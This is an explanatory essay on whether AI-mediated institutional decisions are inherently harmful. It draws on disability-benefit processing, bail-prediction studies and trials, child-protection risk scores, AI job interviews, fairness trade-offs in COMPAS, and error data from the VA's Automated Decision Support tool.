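# Is AI in institutional decisions inherently harmful, and where does the harm begin?

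## What is AI-mediated decision-making, and what would make it inherently harmful?

AI-mediated decision-making is the use of artificial intelligence by courts, benefit agencies, employers, insurers and other institutions in decisions about particular people, such as whether someone gets bail, a pension, a job interview or cover for an operation. A decision is AI-mediated if an AI system supplied, filtered, scored, drafted or settled something that could change the outcome. The term covers both a judge who glances at a computed estimate before setting bail and an agency whose software rejects an application without any human involvement.

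Lawmakers and campaigners have used similar definitions of AI-mediated decision-making. A 2019 US bill, included in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, covered any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2024), a digital-rights group, likewise counts rules and models that "make or support decisions". Both definitions include decision support, in which AI output goes to a human who formally makes the decision, and fully automated decisions, which take effect without a human considering the case.

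### The kinds of system

Wyden and Crapo (2024) divided AI into rules-based programs ("expert systems"), predictive algorithms and generative AI in a letter to the US Social Security Administration. At the time, the two senators led the committee that oversees the agency.

In a rules-based program, a person writes the rule, such as refusing any applicant who earns more than a set amount each month. Anyone who can read the rule can check it. To build a predictive algorithm, developers fit a statistical model to thousands or millions of past cases instead of writing a rule, and the model turns the details of a new case into a number. Often that number is a risk score, an estimate of how likely a person is to do or suffer something, such as missing a court date. To check the model, someone has to measure how often it is wrong, and for whom. Generative AI uses large language models, which developers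 train on enormous amounts of text and which write summaries, drafts and answers. An agent is a language model with access to tools such as databases and forms, so it can carry out a task with several steps with little supervision.

Social Security, which serves 70 million Americans, has moved along this list over time. The senators' letter cites a 1989 article on the agency's expert systems. A predictive model that picks out easy disability claims has run nationally since February 2008, according to the Social Security Administration's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*. The agency's inventory (Social Security Administration, 2024) had fourteen entries, of which eight were models that predict something about a case and none was a text generator. Eleven federal agencies reported 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal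 Agencies* (2025) by GAO, the audit office of Congress. In August 2026 Social Security invited outside advice on using "agentic AI" across its programmes. The Social Security Administration's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) is for planning only and commits the agency to nothing.

Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, but AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside reconstruction of the official list, lists only 1,040 of them as deployed. Much of the rest consists of plans, pilots and retired systems. An executive order of September 29, 2026 directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies. The Social Security Administration is therefore counting its older and simpler systems too when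 it claims, in *Super intelligence at Social Security*, to have used super intelligence for more than 20 years.

Newer kinds of system are used alongside older ones, and a single claim can pass through a fixed earnings rule, a statistical score and a machine-written summary. A system doesn't need to be sophisticated to have power over people. Australia's Robodebt scheme gravely harmed welfare recipients with little more than averaged incomes and automatic letters. Some writers would not call such software AI, but simple automation belongs in this discussion because the label makes no difference to the person who receives the letter.

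### One claim, five degrees of participation

Ruth Dacey is a hypothetical applicant for disability benefits. She is 53 and drove a school bus until she injured her spine, and she has since become depressed. As in the real American system, a federal field office takes her application and passes it to a state office, where an examiner judges the medical evidence. The versions of her case below differ in how much of the examiner's job the software does.

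The first task is collecting and summarising evidence. In *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026), an agency official says a data exchange now delivers medical records "within seconds or minutes". One person's records can exceed 1,000 pages, around 80% of them in no structured format, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), by a task force of disability advocates, former officials and technologists. Some state examiners therefore use a tool called IMAGEN, which organises the file and highlights key evidence. The examiner can still open every page and decide either way. Ruth can send more records if she knows something is missing.

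But suppose the software's summary leaves out a surgeon's note that Ruth cannot sit for more than twenty minutes. A conscientious examiner reads the summary, finds nothing that rules out desk work, and refuses the claim. The AI has had material influence, meaning that the outcome could have been different without it, although it expressed no view on whether she is disabled. A later check may not catch the omission either, because the agency's quality reviewers work from the file that the examiner assembled, as the National Academy of Social Insurance points out. An AI with a small role in a decision can therefore have a large influence on the outcome. A dispute of this kind is already under way at the Department of Veterans Affairs. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* describes a rise in errors, and the department denies that automated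 evidence-gathering explains it.

At the next degree, the software flags the case. In the 2024 inventory, one model picked out suspicious online claims for staff to examine before anyone ruled on them, and another moved cases that looked likely to succeed at a hearing towards the front of the queue. A flag changes when a person looks at a case and how closely, but leaves the outcome open. The examiner sees that the system has flagged Ruth's claim, perhaps without seeing why, while Ruth notices only that her claim is moving quickly or slowly. The Social Security Administration's *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024), which covers the fast-track scheme for easy claims, instructs field staff not to tell claimants that the system has selected them unless they ask. Ruth would probably not be among them, since most of the fast-tracked cases involve cancer. Her place in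 the queue still matters. The benefit is a legal entitlement, so another claimant's quick approval takes nothing from her directly, but the task force worries about hard cases that languish for months or years while the easy ones go through.

A flag is often based on a score. In the fast-track scheme, the software scores each electronic claim as the field office transfers it, and the claims representative sees only an alert if the case qualifies. If the examiner instead saw that Ruth's claim had a 31% chance of approval, they would be free to ignore the number, but it may be hard to read an ambiguous scan in quite the same way afterwards. Ruth can change the input, but so can the staff who record it. The Social Security Administration tells them to use the claimant's own words for conditions and to be careful with abbreviations, because the model needs complete information. A clerk's shorthand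 could thus shift a score without anyone noticing. It is harder for Ruth to learn how the score works. In its catalogue entry for the data, *Predictive Model For Quick Decision (PMD)*, the agency warns that they could give "an unfair advantage" to people who obtain them. The worry is reasonable, since applicants who knew what raised the score could write to fit it, but Ruth would need much the same knowledge to find a mistake.

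Next, the software recommends refusing the claim and drafts the reasons. Social Security has tools that come close to this. One, called Insight, checks the text of appeal decisions and alerts adjudicators to possible defects, and the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes a project to flag problems in the reasoning behind decisions and give adjudicators feedback in real time. Neither is described as proposing the result. If software did so, the examiner could still override it, meaning make a decision that departs from its recommendation. How usable that power is depends on how much extra work it takes. Wyden and Crapo asked the agency what extra steps, if any, a reviewer who disagrees with the system must take. Another concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The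 National Academy of Social Insurance expects little of it while staff are still testing a new tool, and more as the tool becomes routine and the backlog puts pressure on staff.

Ruth cannot tell whether the examiner worked out the reasons in her letter or clicked to accept them. An official of the Department of Veterans Affairs assured Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim there, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. An official could give the same assurance about Ruth's claim at every degree of AI involvement described so far, from the summary to the drafted refusal. Ruth would then know who signed the decision, but not how much of the judgement was that person's own.

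At the last degree of automation, the software itself refuses the claim. The letter goes out, and no examiner considers the case unless Ruth appeals, which is her only way to change the outcome. The task force's report draws on work by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, about state Medicaid programmes that allocate home care by algorithm. It warns that contractors' claims of commercial secrecy can keep people from the information they would need to understand a decision. For Social Security, it recommends tools that leave the final decision to humans.

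### What Ruth is owed, and compared with what

Due process is the duty to give people notice, reasons and a hearing before taking something important from them. *Determination of Disability*, a policy statement by AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, calls for a right to challenge a decision before losing benefits, since someone who lives on the money cannot wait for a correction.

A decision is contestable if the affected person can challenge it before someone with the power to change it. On paper, Ruth can ask the state office to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, the agency's Appeals Council and finally a federal court. *Quick Disability Determination Cases*, a statistical study on the agency's website, describes this sequence. A system is auditable if its builders and users have designed and documented it so that someone independent can find out how it decides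 and whose cases it gets wrong. A decision can be contestable even when the system behind it is not auditable. If the summarising tool drops every surgeon's note that arrives as a faxed image, Ruth may win her appeal, but the tool will go on dropping notes from other people's files, and no single claimant can see the pattern.

Legitimacy is an institution's right to have its decisions accepted, which is separate from whether those decisions are correct. An office that settled claims by drawing lots would sometimes refuse people correctly, but those people would have little reason to accept the decision.

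An AI-mediated system can be compared with the existing institution, an ideal one, or a reform that could be achieved without AI, and much of the argument about AI is about which baseline to use. The existing institution can itself be slow and inconsistent. The average wait for a first decision on a disability claim rose from 110 days in 2017 to 231 in August 2024, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance. The agency has more recently reported that the average wait has fallen by almost 45 days since January 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. Some administrative law judges granted 10% of the claims before them while others granted 90%, though that spread has since narrowed. The task force estimates that 48% of the initial refusals that claimants appeal end in approval. A tool that halved Ruth's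 wait and made as many mistakes as today's examiners would be better than the present office but worse than an ideal one. Whether it would be better than the same office with more examiners is unclear, and the task force, which attributes much of the backlog to understaffing, would want that comparison made.

### What "inherent" could mean

Harm is inherent if it follows from using AI in decisions at all, whatever the safeguards. It is contingent if it depends on how people build, use or govern the system, in which case they could remove it. People who call AI-mediated decisions inherently harmful may be making any of three claims.

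One view is that AI-mediated decisions wrong people whatever their results. If the software refuses Ruth's claim correctly, within a day, and gives accurate reasons, she still has a complaint on this view, because no person weighed her case. Neither better accuracy figures nor better software would answer that complaint. The view is strongest where the software decides alone, and its supporters have to say whether using software only to score the file or sort the pages also wrongs her.

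AI could also be inherently harmful if its design causes harm whenever people use it as intended. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, argue that AI systems are built in a way that erodes expertise, short-circuits decision-making and isolates people from one another. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, stresses that their argument covers normal operation as well as misuse. Unlike the complaint that no person weighed the case, this claim is about effects, so evidence can count for or against it. Hartzog and Silbey make the claim about "current AI systems", so it might not apply to a system designed differently.

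The last is that harm is frequent but avoidable. The National Academy of Social Insurance takes roughly this view of bias against disabled people, which it regards as a special risk and a reason to manage AI properly, not to avoid it. Strictly speaking, such harm is contingent, not inherent. People may call it inherent because, if avoiding it takes staff time that an overstretched office doesn't have, claimants may experience it about as regularly as if it were built in. But avoidable harm, even when frequent, is a reason to pay for safeguards or to delay using AI until someone does, while harm that no safeguard can prevent is a reason not to use AI at all.

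Some people hold that AI in institutional decisions is harmful in itself, either because it wrongs the person the institution judges or because its design damages the institution. Others see it as an improvement. The Open Government Partnership's *Automated Decision-Making, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence* says that automated decision-making can potentially make governments "fairer, more efficient, and more effective", provided that it comes with oversight and safeguards. A third group accepts some uses and holds that harm begins past some point, usually where AI's role is hidden or where nobody can check or challenge it. EFF, for example, asks for transparency and due process, and for government systems that people can interpret, explain and audit. It adds that many of the most popular AI architectures do not meet these conditions today.

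## Can AI make institutional decisions more accurate and fairer?

The best-known evidence that software could outdo officials comes from bail hearings. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, this decision rests on a prediction of whether the defendant, once free, would skip court or commit a new crime, not on guilt or punishment. In New York, the judge may consider only the risk of skipping court. Bail suits a predictive algorithm unusually well because the decision depends on one prediction and later events often show whether it was right. In a disability claim like Ruth Dacey's, later events rarely show whether the claimant could have held down a job.

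### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017, published in a journal in 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants who came before New York City judges for a release decision after arrests between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, leaving out race and ethnicity, to estimate the probability that the defendant would miss a court date. The method, gradient-boosted decision trees, builds a long series of small branching rules, each of which corrects the errors of the rules before it. For convenience, the paper calls a missed court date a "crime", so its headline figures for crime in New York are figures for missed court dates.

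The judges and the algorithm disagreed most about the riskiest people. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the top 1% for risk. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear, compared with 15.2% of all released defendants.

That comparison is suggestive, but it leaves out everyone in jail. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Suppose judges notice something that the records omit, such as a gang tattoo, and jail every young man who has one. The young men they release will look fairly safe in the data, and an algorithm trained on those data will underestimate the risk of the young men in jail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the officials being tested also determine which outcomes are recorded.

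Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by comparing strict and lenient judges. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, defendants' recorded characteristics had no systematic relation to the judge's leniency, so judges in effect received cases at random from the same pool. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If all judges ranked defendants by risk and differed only in how much risk they accepted, the stricter group would have jailed the riskiest of the people the lenient group released. All the extra detainees could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did. The others came from across the whole range of risk.

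Because of these mistakes, the stricter group's extra jailing reduced missed court dates by 9.9%, whereas jailing the same number of people in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1%. This is the most secure part of the argument because it concerns only the effect of jailing more of the people whom lenient judges released, and there are records of how those people behaved.

The study's best-known numbers come from a more ambitious simulation, in which predicted risk decides every case. With the same share of defendants in jail, missed court dates would fall by 24.7%. With the same number of missed court dates, the share of defendants in jail would fall from 26.4% to 15.4%, or about 42% fewer people. The researchers had to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so they assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. They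 also tested an extreme assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. Under that assumption, the reduction in missed court dates was 58% as large, and the reduction in jailing was 44% as large. A repeat of the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, which counted both missed court dates and new arrests as "crime", gave smaller gains of 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail.

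Experienced judges did much worse than a model with a few dozen facts about each person, and inconsistency seems to be part of the reason. The researchers trained another model to predict judges' decisions, using no information about defendants' later behaviour. Jailing people in the order given by this second model worked better than the judges' actual decisions, and achieved roughly half of the improvement that the risk model offered. Whatever pushes a judge away from usual practice in a particular case, perhaps a mood or the defendant's appearance, seems to make the prediction worse on average. A judge who sees the person may well know more than the file contains, which is a common defence of human discretion, but in this dataset the extra knowledge did not help.

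The algorithm's effect on racial disparity depends on how the release rule is written. If it had ranked defendants by risk alone, the jail would have stayed about as unequal as before, with Black and Hispanic people making up 90.1% of those detained, compared with 88.9% under the judges. The researchers then ranked white, Black and Hispanic defendants separately and stopped jailing Black and Hispanic defendants once their numbers matched the judges' totals. This kept almost all of the reduction in missed court dates. Missed court dates would still have fallen if each minority group's share of the jail had been capped at its share of all defendants, which would have made the jail less unequal than it was under the judges. A drawback of such rules is that a white defendant can be jailed at a level of risk at which a Black defendant is released.

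All these gains assume that judges always follow the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues do not propose letting an algorithm decide, and they point out that only an experiment could show the actual effect of giving judges one.

### A trial with a real judge

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment of this kind with an existing tool, the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses nine factors to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the estimates into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", under which the defendant goes free without depositing money. For two and a half years, half of eligible defendants had an assessment at their first hearing and half did not, according to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt,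 2019). The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* notes that the court commissioners who hold these hearings need not follow the recommendation.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compared one judge's decisions with and without the assessment. An earlier version of the paper (2024) describes the dataset as interim data on 1,891 first arrests, covering around 40% of the trial's cases.

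Random assignment helps with the selective labels problem. Because chance determined which cases came with a score, the two halves should contain about the same proportion of people who would offend if released on a signature bond. The researchers can count the people in each half who were released this way and then offended. If there are fewer in the half with scores, the judge must have imposed cash bail on more of the people who would have offended. The same reasoning works for people who would not have offended. The researchers can therefore tell whether the score made the judge wrong less often, but not how often the judge was wrong overall.

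The score did not significantly reduce the judge's rate of mistakes for any of the three outcomes. It did have some influence, since the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases without the score and about 75% with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates for mistakes as relatively precise, which makes it harder to argue that the trial was too small to detect a large benefit.

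The researchers also asked what would have happened if the formula had decided alone. The trial had no such group, and where the judge imposed cash bail but the formula favoured release, nobody can observe what release would have led to. They therefore calculated the best and worst results for the formula that the data allow. The whole range suggests that the formula would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, meaning bail for people who would not have offended. This pattern was particularly strong for non-white defendants. There was no clear reduction in releases that ended badly to offset it.

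Whether the judge or the formula is better depends partly on how someone weighs the two kinds of mistake. For violent crime, the judge did better for anyone who thinks an unnecessary cash bail is at least about a third as bad as a release that ends in violence. Below that weight, the comparison was inconclusive. The formula did not clearly beat the judge at any weight the researchers tried, from one hundredth to one hundred.

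They ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an openly available language model from 2024, by giving it the assessment's inputs and asking for a decision. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and made more mistakes overall. Language models have improved greatly since then, so this result is out of date. The judge also never saw the model's answers, so we cannot tell from this result whether a language model would be a useful adviser to an adjudicator.

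### Why the simulation and the trial disagree

The New York study compares judges with a simulated algorithm whose recommendations are always followed, so it doesn't account for officials overriding them. In Dane County, the judge saw the recommendations and still rejected about a quarter of them. Judges can respond more strongly to guidance than that. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia with 16 judges and 1,920 cases, in which judges who received statistical guidelines released more low-risk defendants and fewer high-risk ones.

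The compliance problem cannot explain why the Dane County formula did badly when it decided alone. The most likely explanation is its threshold for imposing cash bail. In the cases without a score, the formula would have imposed cash bail on about 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on about 25%. A stricter threshold produces more unnecessary bail even if the formula ranks defendants well. The New York simulation avoided this problem by holding the share of people in jail fixed and changing only who was jailed. The Dane County result is therefore good evidence against that formula with that threshold, and weaker evidence against ranking defendants by risk. This distinction may not help a county choosing a tool, because the threshold comes with the tool.

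The tools also differed. The New York model could find complicated combinations of facts in hundreds of thousands of cases, and it yielded a 25% larger gain than a standard statistical regression would have, while the Dane County assessment adds up nine factors. The Dane County trial also had only one judge, who may have been a good one. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) tested, judge by judge, whether any consistent view of the drawbacks of jailing and release could explain New York's bail decisions. It estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The true share could be higher, but if bad prediction is concentrated in some judges, a trial with one judge could easily find nothing to improve.

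I don't think either study refutes the other. New York's records contain information about risk that judges fail to use, and Dane County's experience suggests that showing judges a number is a poor way to get them to use that information. The wider literature fits this reading. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, Dyevre (2026) concludes that decision aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

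Bail is also a favourable case, and success there may not carry over to other decisions. A sentence reflects deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the chance of reoffending, so a model that predicts reoffending better than a judge would not necessarily sentence better. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem "omitted payoff bias", and chose bail because little besides risk is supposed to enter the decision. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) attribute much of the disappointing performance of algorithms in the justice system to poor design of this sort, in which designers predict one measurable outcome and neglect what else judges care about, or what judges know that the data lack. If they are right, tools should do better where people and software each have information that the other lacks.

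### Child protection

One such setting is the child-protection hotline. American agencies receive about four million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect, and staff have minutes to decide which families to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers reviewed the calls each weekday morning. For a random half of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20. The score estimated how likely the agency was to remove the child from home within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. The trial lasted 17 months and covered 4,681 children.

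Workers did not have to consult the score, but they did so in at least 73% of cases where they could. The researchers then linked the children to statewide hospital records, which neither the software's developers nor the workers had used. Children whose families had a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations, and the number of children with the worst records fell by much more. The agency investigated about the same share of families as before, roughly 30%, so the improvement did not come from more investigations.

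Workers with the score investigated more of the children who were in danger and fewer of those who were doing well, but they did not investigate more of the children with high scores, so the benefit did not come from obeying the score either. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved teams from searching through the family's history and let them focus on the present allegation, which the software had no access to. Notes from the meetings support this, since teams with the score talked more about family structure and about what had changed at home. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases. The researchers also estimated that an algorithm without any workers would probably have done worse than the workers with the score, though this comparison, like the one in Dane County, rests on a calculation and not on a trial group.

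This is the best evidence so far that a score can improve real decisions about people, but it has weaknesses. The result for the combined index is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers planned the index's components in advance but not the index itself. The finding on the worst-affected children was not in the original plan either. Hospital visits measure abuse only indirectly, and the trial needs repeating elsewhere. Grimon and Mills describe a similar experiment at another agency, which found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but COVID disruption and the randomisation method left it with too little statistical power to detect effects on children.

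The evidence on fairness is weaker still. When workers had the score, gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large, but none of those reductions was statistically significant, and Black children made up only about 4% of the sample. The change in who was investigated was clearer. Without the score, workers investigated Black children at much higher rates than others, even after allowing for risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, with no detectable rise in harm. This is a hopeful result for those who worry that software trained on biased records must make an institution more biased, but the trial included too few Black children to settle the question.

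### Job interviews

A hiring experiment tested AI as a collector of evidence, the earliest role software might have played in Ruth's claim. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel had a spoken AI agent interview job applicants, while human recruiters made the hiring decisions. The 48 postings advertised entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Applicants were randomly assigned an AI interviewer, a human one or a choice between them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, reports that 53,660 of the about 67,000 randomised applicants were in the direct comparison between AI and human interviewers.

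Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. The figures for starting and staying are more informative than the one for offers, because an interviewer who made weak candidates look better could also raise the number of offers, but more of those hired would probably leave quickly. Since starts and retention rose by almost the same proportion, the extra recruits seem to have lasted about as well as the others, at least for the first month.

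About 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, applicants found the agent less natural, and recruiters took about twice as long to review its interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Still, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns against generalising from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Staying a month in a call-centre job is also a modest test of whether a hiring decision was accurate. The experiment gives some reason to think that software can gather evidence at least as well as a hurried recruiter, but it doesn't support letting software choose whom to hire.

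### Rival meanings of "fairer"

Accuracy is fairly easy to define, though hard to measure. Fairness is harder to define because reasonable definitions conflict. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 analysis by Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, examined people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend over the next two years, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that such a score meant much the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten people who received one went on to reoffend, whether Black or white.

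Both claims were roughly correct. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that they follow from an identity that any yes-or-no classification must satisfy:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The symbols have these meanings for a tool that predicts reoffending:

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool nevertheless labels high risk.
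- p, the base rate, is the share of the whole group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend whom the tool failed to label high risk.

The identity follows from counting. The tool correctly labels a fraction p × (1 − FNR) of the group as high-risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two expressions gives the fraction of the group wrongly labeled high-risk. Dividing that by 1 − p, the fraction who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

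Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in how many reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags as likely to reoffend do so, and it fails to flag 30% of those who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 (p = 50%) | 200 (p = 20%) |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 583 | 233 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 233 of 500 | 93 of 800 |
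| False positive rate | 47% | 12% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same proportion of reoffenders in each. Yet people who would never reoffend are four times as likely to be labelled high risk in group A as in group B. Correcting this means giving up one of these equalities. If the designers set the false positive rate at, say, 25% in both groups and still miss 30% of reoffenders, 74% of the people labelled high risk in group A will reoffend, but only 41% in group B. If they instead keep the label equally reliable and lower group A's false positive rate to 12%, the tool will miss more than 80% of reoffenders in group A. The conflict would disappear only if prediction were perfect or both groups reoffended at the same rate.

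The base rate is open to dispute because studies of reoffending usually count new arrests or charges, not crimes. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, that group's measured base rate rises, and its innocent members become more likely to be labelled high-risk. The New York study's main outcome, missed court dates, has the advantage of depending less on police choices.

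Claims that AI makes decisions fairer therefore mean little unless we know which measure improved. Kleinberg and colleagues counted who was in jail, but that calculation did not measure how often harmless members of each group were jailed. Grimon and Mills measured harm to children and investigations of low-risk families. Averages can also hide disparities. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* reports an audit of about 497,000 matches between candidates and vacancies at a public employment service, which found equality overall but disparities by salary and age.

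Choosing between these measures means deciding who should bear the mistakes. A defendant who would have returned to court has most reason to care about the false positive rate, because a false positive may put him in jail. A judge who has to act on a label has reason to want it to mean the same for everyone. More accurate software can reduce both kinds of mistake, but someone still has to decide who should bear those that remain. Removing the software wouldn't avoid this choice, because the identity applies equally to a judge working alone. Her decisions also have a false positive rate for each group, although those rates are very hard to compare without a trial like Dane County's.

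## Can AI make institutions faster without making them worse?

Ruth Dacey would wait months for a disability decision, and for most of that time nobody would be working on her file. The office asks her hospitals for records and waits for them. An examiner reads what arrives, may send Ruth for a medical examination and wait for the results, then weighs the evidence and writes the reasons. If Ruth objects, a reviewer reads the file and may send it back for more evidence. Software can shorten any of these stages, but whether Ruth gets a correct decision sooner depends on what happens at the others.

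### How delay arises and moves

The US Department of Veterans Affairs compensates former service members for injuries and illnesses connected with their service. In 2026 it had about 600,000 pending claims, 80% of them still in evidence gathering, according to FedScoop. By Little's law, a basic result in queueing theory, the number of pending cases in a steady system equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days each one stays. The department completes about 3 million claims a year, or 8,200 a day, so 600,000 pending claims imply an average stay of about 73 days, 58 of them in evidence gathering. This is an approximation, because the queue has been shrinking, but it is close to the 80.7 days the department reports, according to MeriTalk. Software that only sped up the writing of decisions would not shorten the 58 days spent gathering evidence.

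Speeding up one stage can also lengthen the queue at the next. Suppose an office decides 60 claims a week, one claimant in six appeals, and the reviewers can handle at most ten appeals a week. If software raises output to 90 decisions a week, 15 appeals arrive, and the reviewers fall behind by five a week even though the decisions are as good as before.

Mistakes add to the problem, because a case that comes back needs a second decision. If an office makes 1,000 decisions a month and 10% come back, it settles 900 cases for good. If a new tool raises output to 1,200 decisions but 25% come back, the office still settles only 900, even though its managers could truthfully report a 20% rise in output.

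Official waiting times can miss this. A veteran who disputes a decision can ask for a higher-level review, in which a senior specialist re-examines the file without new evidence. If the reviewer finds a processing error, the department opens a new claim. The department aims to complete the review and the new claim in an average of 125 days each, and reports them separately, according to the VA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog. A veteran could wait 80 days for a wrong refusal, 125 for the review and another 125 for the corrected decision, a total of 330 days with both later stages on target. CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans, points out that the veteran experiences it all as one wait.

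### What Automated Decision Support does

In December 2021 the department introduced a tool called Automated Decision Support to speed up evidence gathering. When a veteran files a claim for a condition it covers, the tool collects medical records from the department and from the veteran's time in service, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary. It then assesses whether the evidence is sufficient and orders a medical examination if it is not. A human rater uses the summary as a reference when judging how severe the condition is, how far it stems from military service and how much the department should pay.

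The tool handled nearly 300,000 claims in 2023 and was handling 50,000 a month by April 2026, according to an investigation KSL published from The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University. The department plans to use it on 90% of claims by the end of 2027.

Judging whether a file is complete is a different job from summarising it, and carries a particular legal risk. The department has a "duty to assist" veterans in obtaining the evidence for their claims. If a file reaches the rater without an examination that the veteran needed, the department has broken that duty, however carefully the rater reads the file.

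Problems appeared early, in a project on high blood pressure that began in the same month and was apparently the tool's first version. Officials had chosen blood pressure because the rules for rating it are objective. Even so, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) found summary sheets with missing or wrong readings and missing medications. The sheets also lacked context, such as whether a reading came from an emergency room visit. The software did not search all of the department's health records, so raters still had to review everything themselves.

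The inspectors sampled 60 claims and found that 16 (27%) ended in inaccurate decisions. They mainly blamed guidance that project managers had given to raters, which differed from the department's manual, so the 27% should not be read as the software's error rate. They were also troubled by how little the managers knew. Internal reviewers had reported 100% accuracy for sheets that the inspectors found deficient, and a contractor later found problems in every sheet it examined. The department also could not tell whether the project saved time, since it might have been faster only because staff gave these claims priority.

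### Why recorded errors rose fivefold

The department counted more than 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal 2021, which ended just before the tool arrived, and more than 329,000 in fiscal 2026. Part of the increase reflects a larger workload, but the recorded error rate also rose substantially. The department decided 2,517,519 claims in fiscal 2024, according to the White House's *ICYMI* (2025), and more than 3 million in fiscal 2025. It passed 2 million in the first eight months of fiscal 2026, according to *VA processes 2 million disability benefits claims in record time* (2026) from the American Legion, a veterans' organisation. At that pace it would decide about 3 million claims over the full year, which makes roughly 11 recorded errors per 100 claims. In fiscal 2021 it decided well over a million claims, so the rate was below 7 per 100.

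Recorded errors are a poor measure of actual errors, however, because the department records one only when a veteran challenges a decision. Its press secretary, Quinn Slaven, told The Beam that the number of denials going to higher-level review had quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. If reviewers had kept finding errors at the same rate, four times as many reviews would have raised the count from 66,000 to 264,000. More reviews could therefore explain most of the rise, though the periods don't quite match. But they don't explain why the share of decisions that reviewers sent back rose from about 23% in fiscal 2021 to 35% in fiscal 2026. Slaven did not address that increase when The Beam asked about it. Either the decisions under review got worse, or the veterans who ask for reviews now have better grounds than those who asked before.

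The department's statistics do not separate the tool's mistakes from human ones, but the tool is unlikely to have caused the whole increase of 263,000 errors. At 50,000 claims a month, it handles about 600,000 a year, or a fifth of the total. To cause the whole increase, it would have to add a recorded error to more than four in ten of those claims, even though many veterans never ask for a review. This calculation is rough because some claims may produce several errors.

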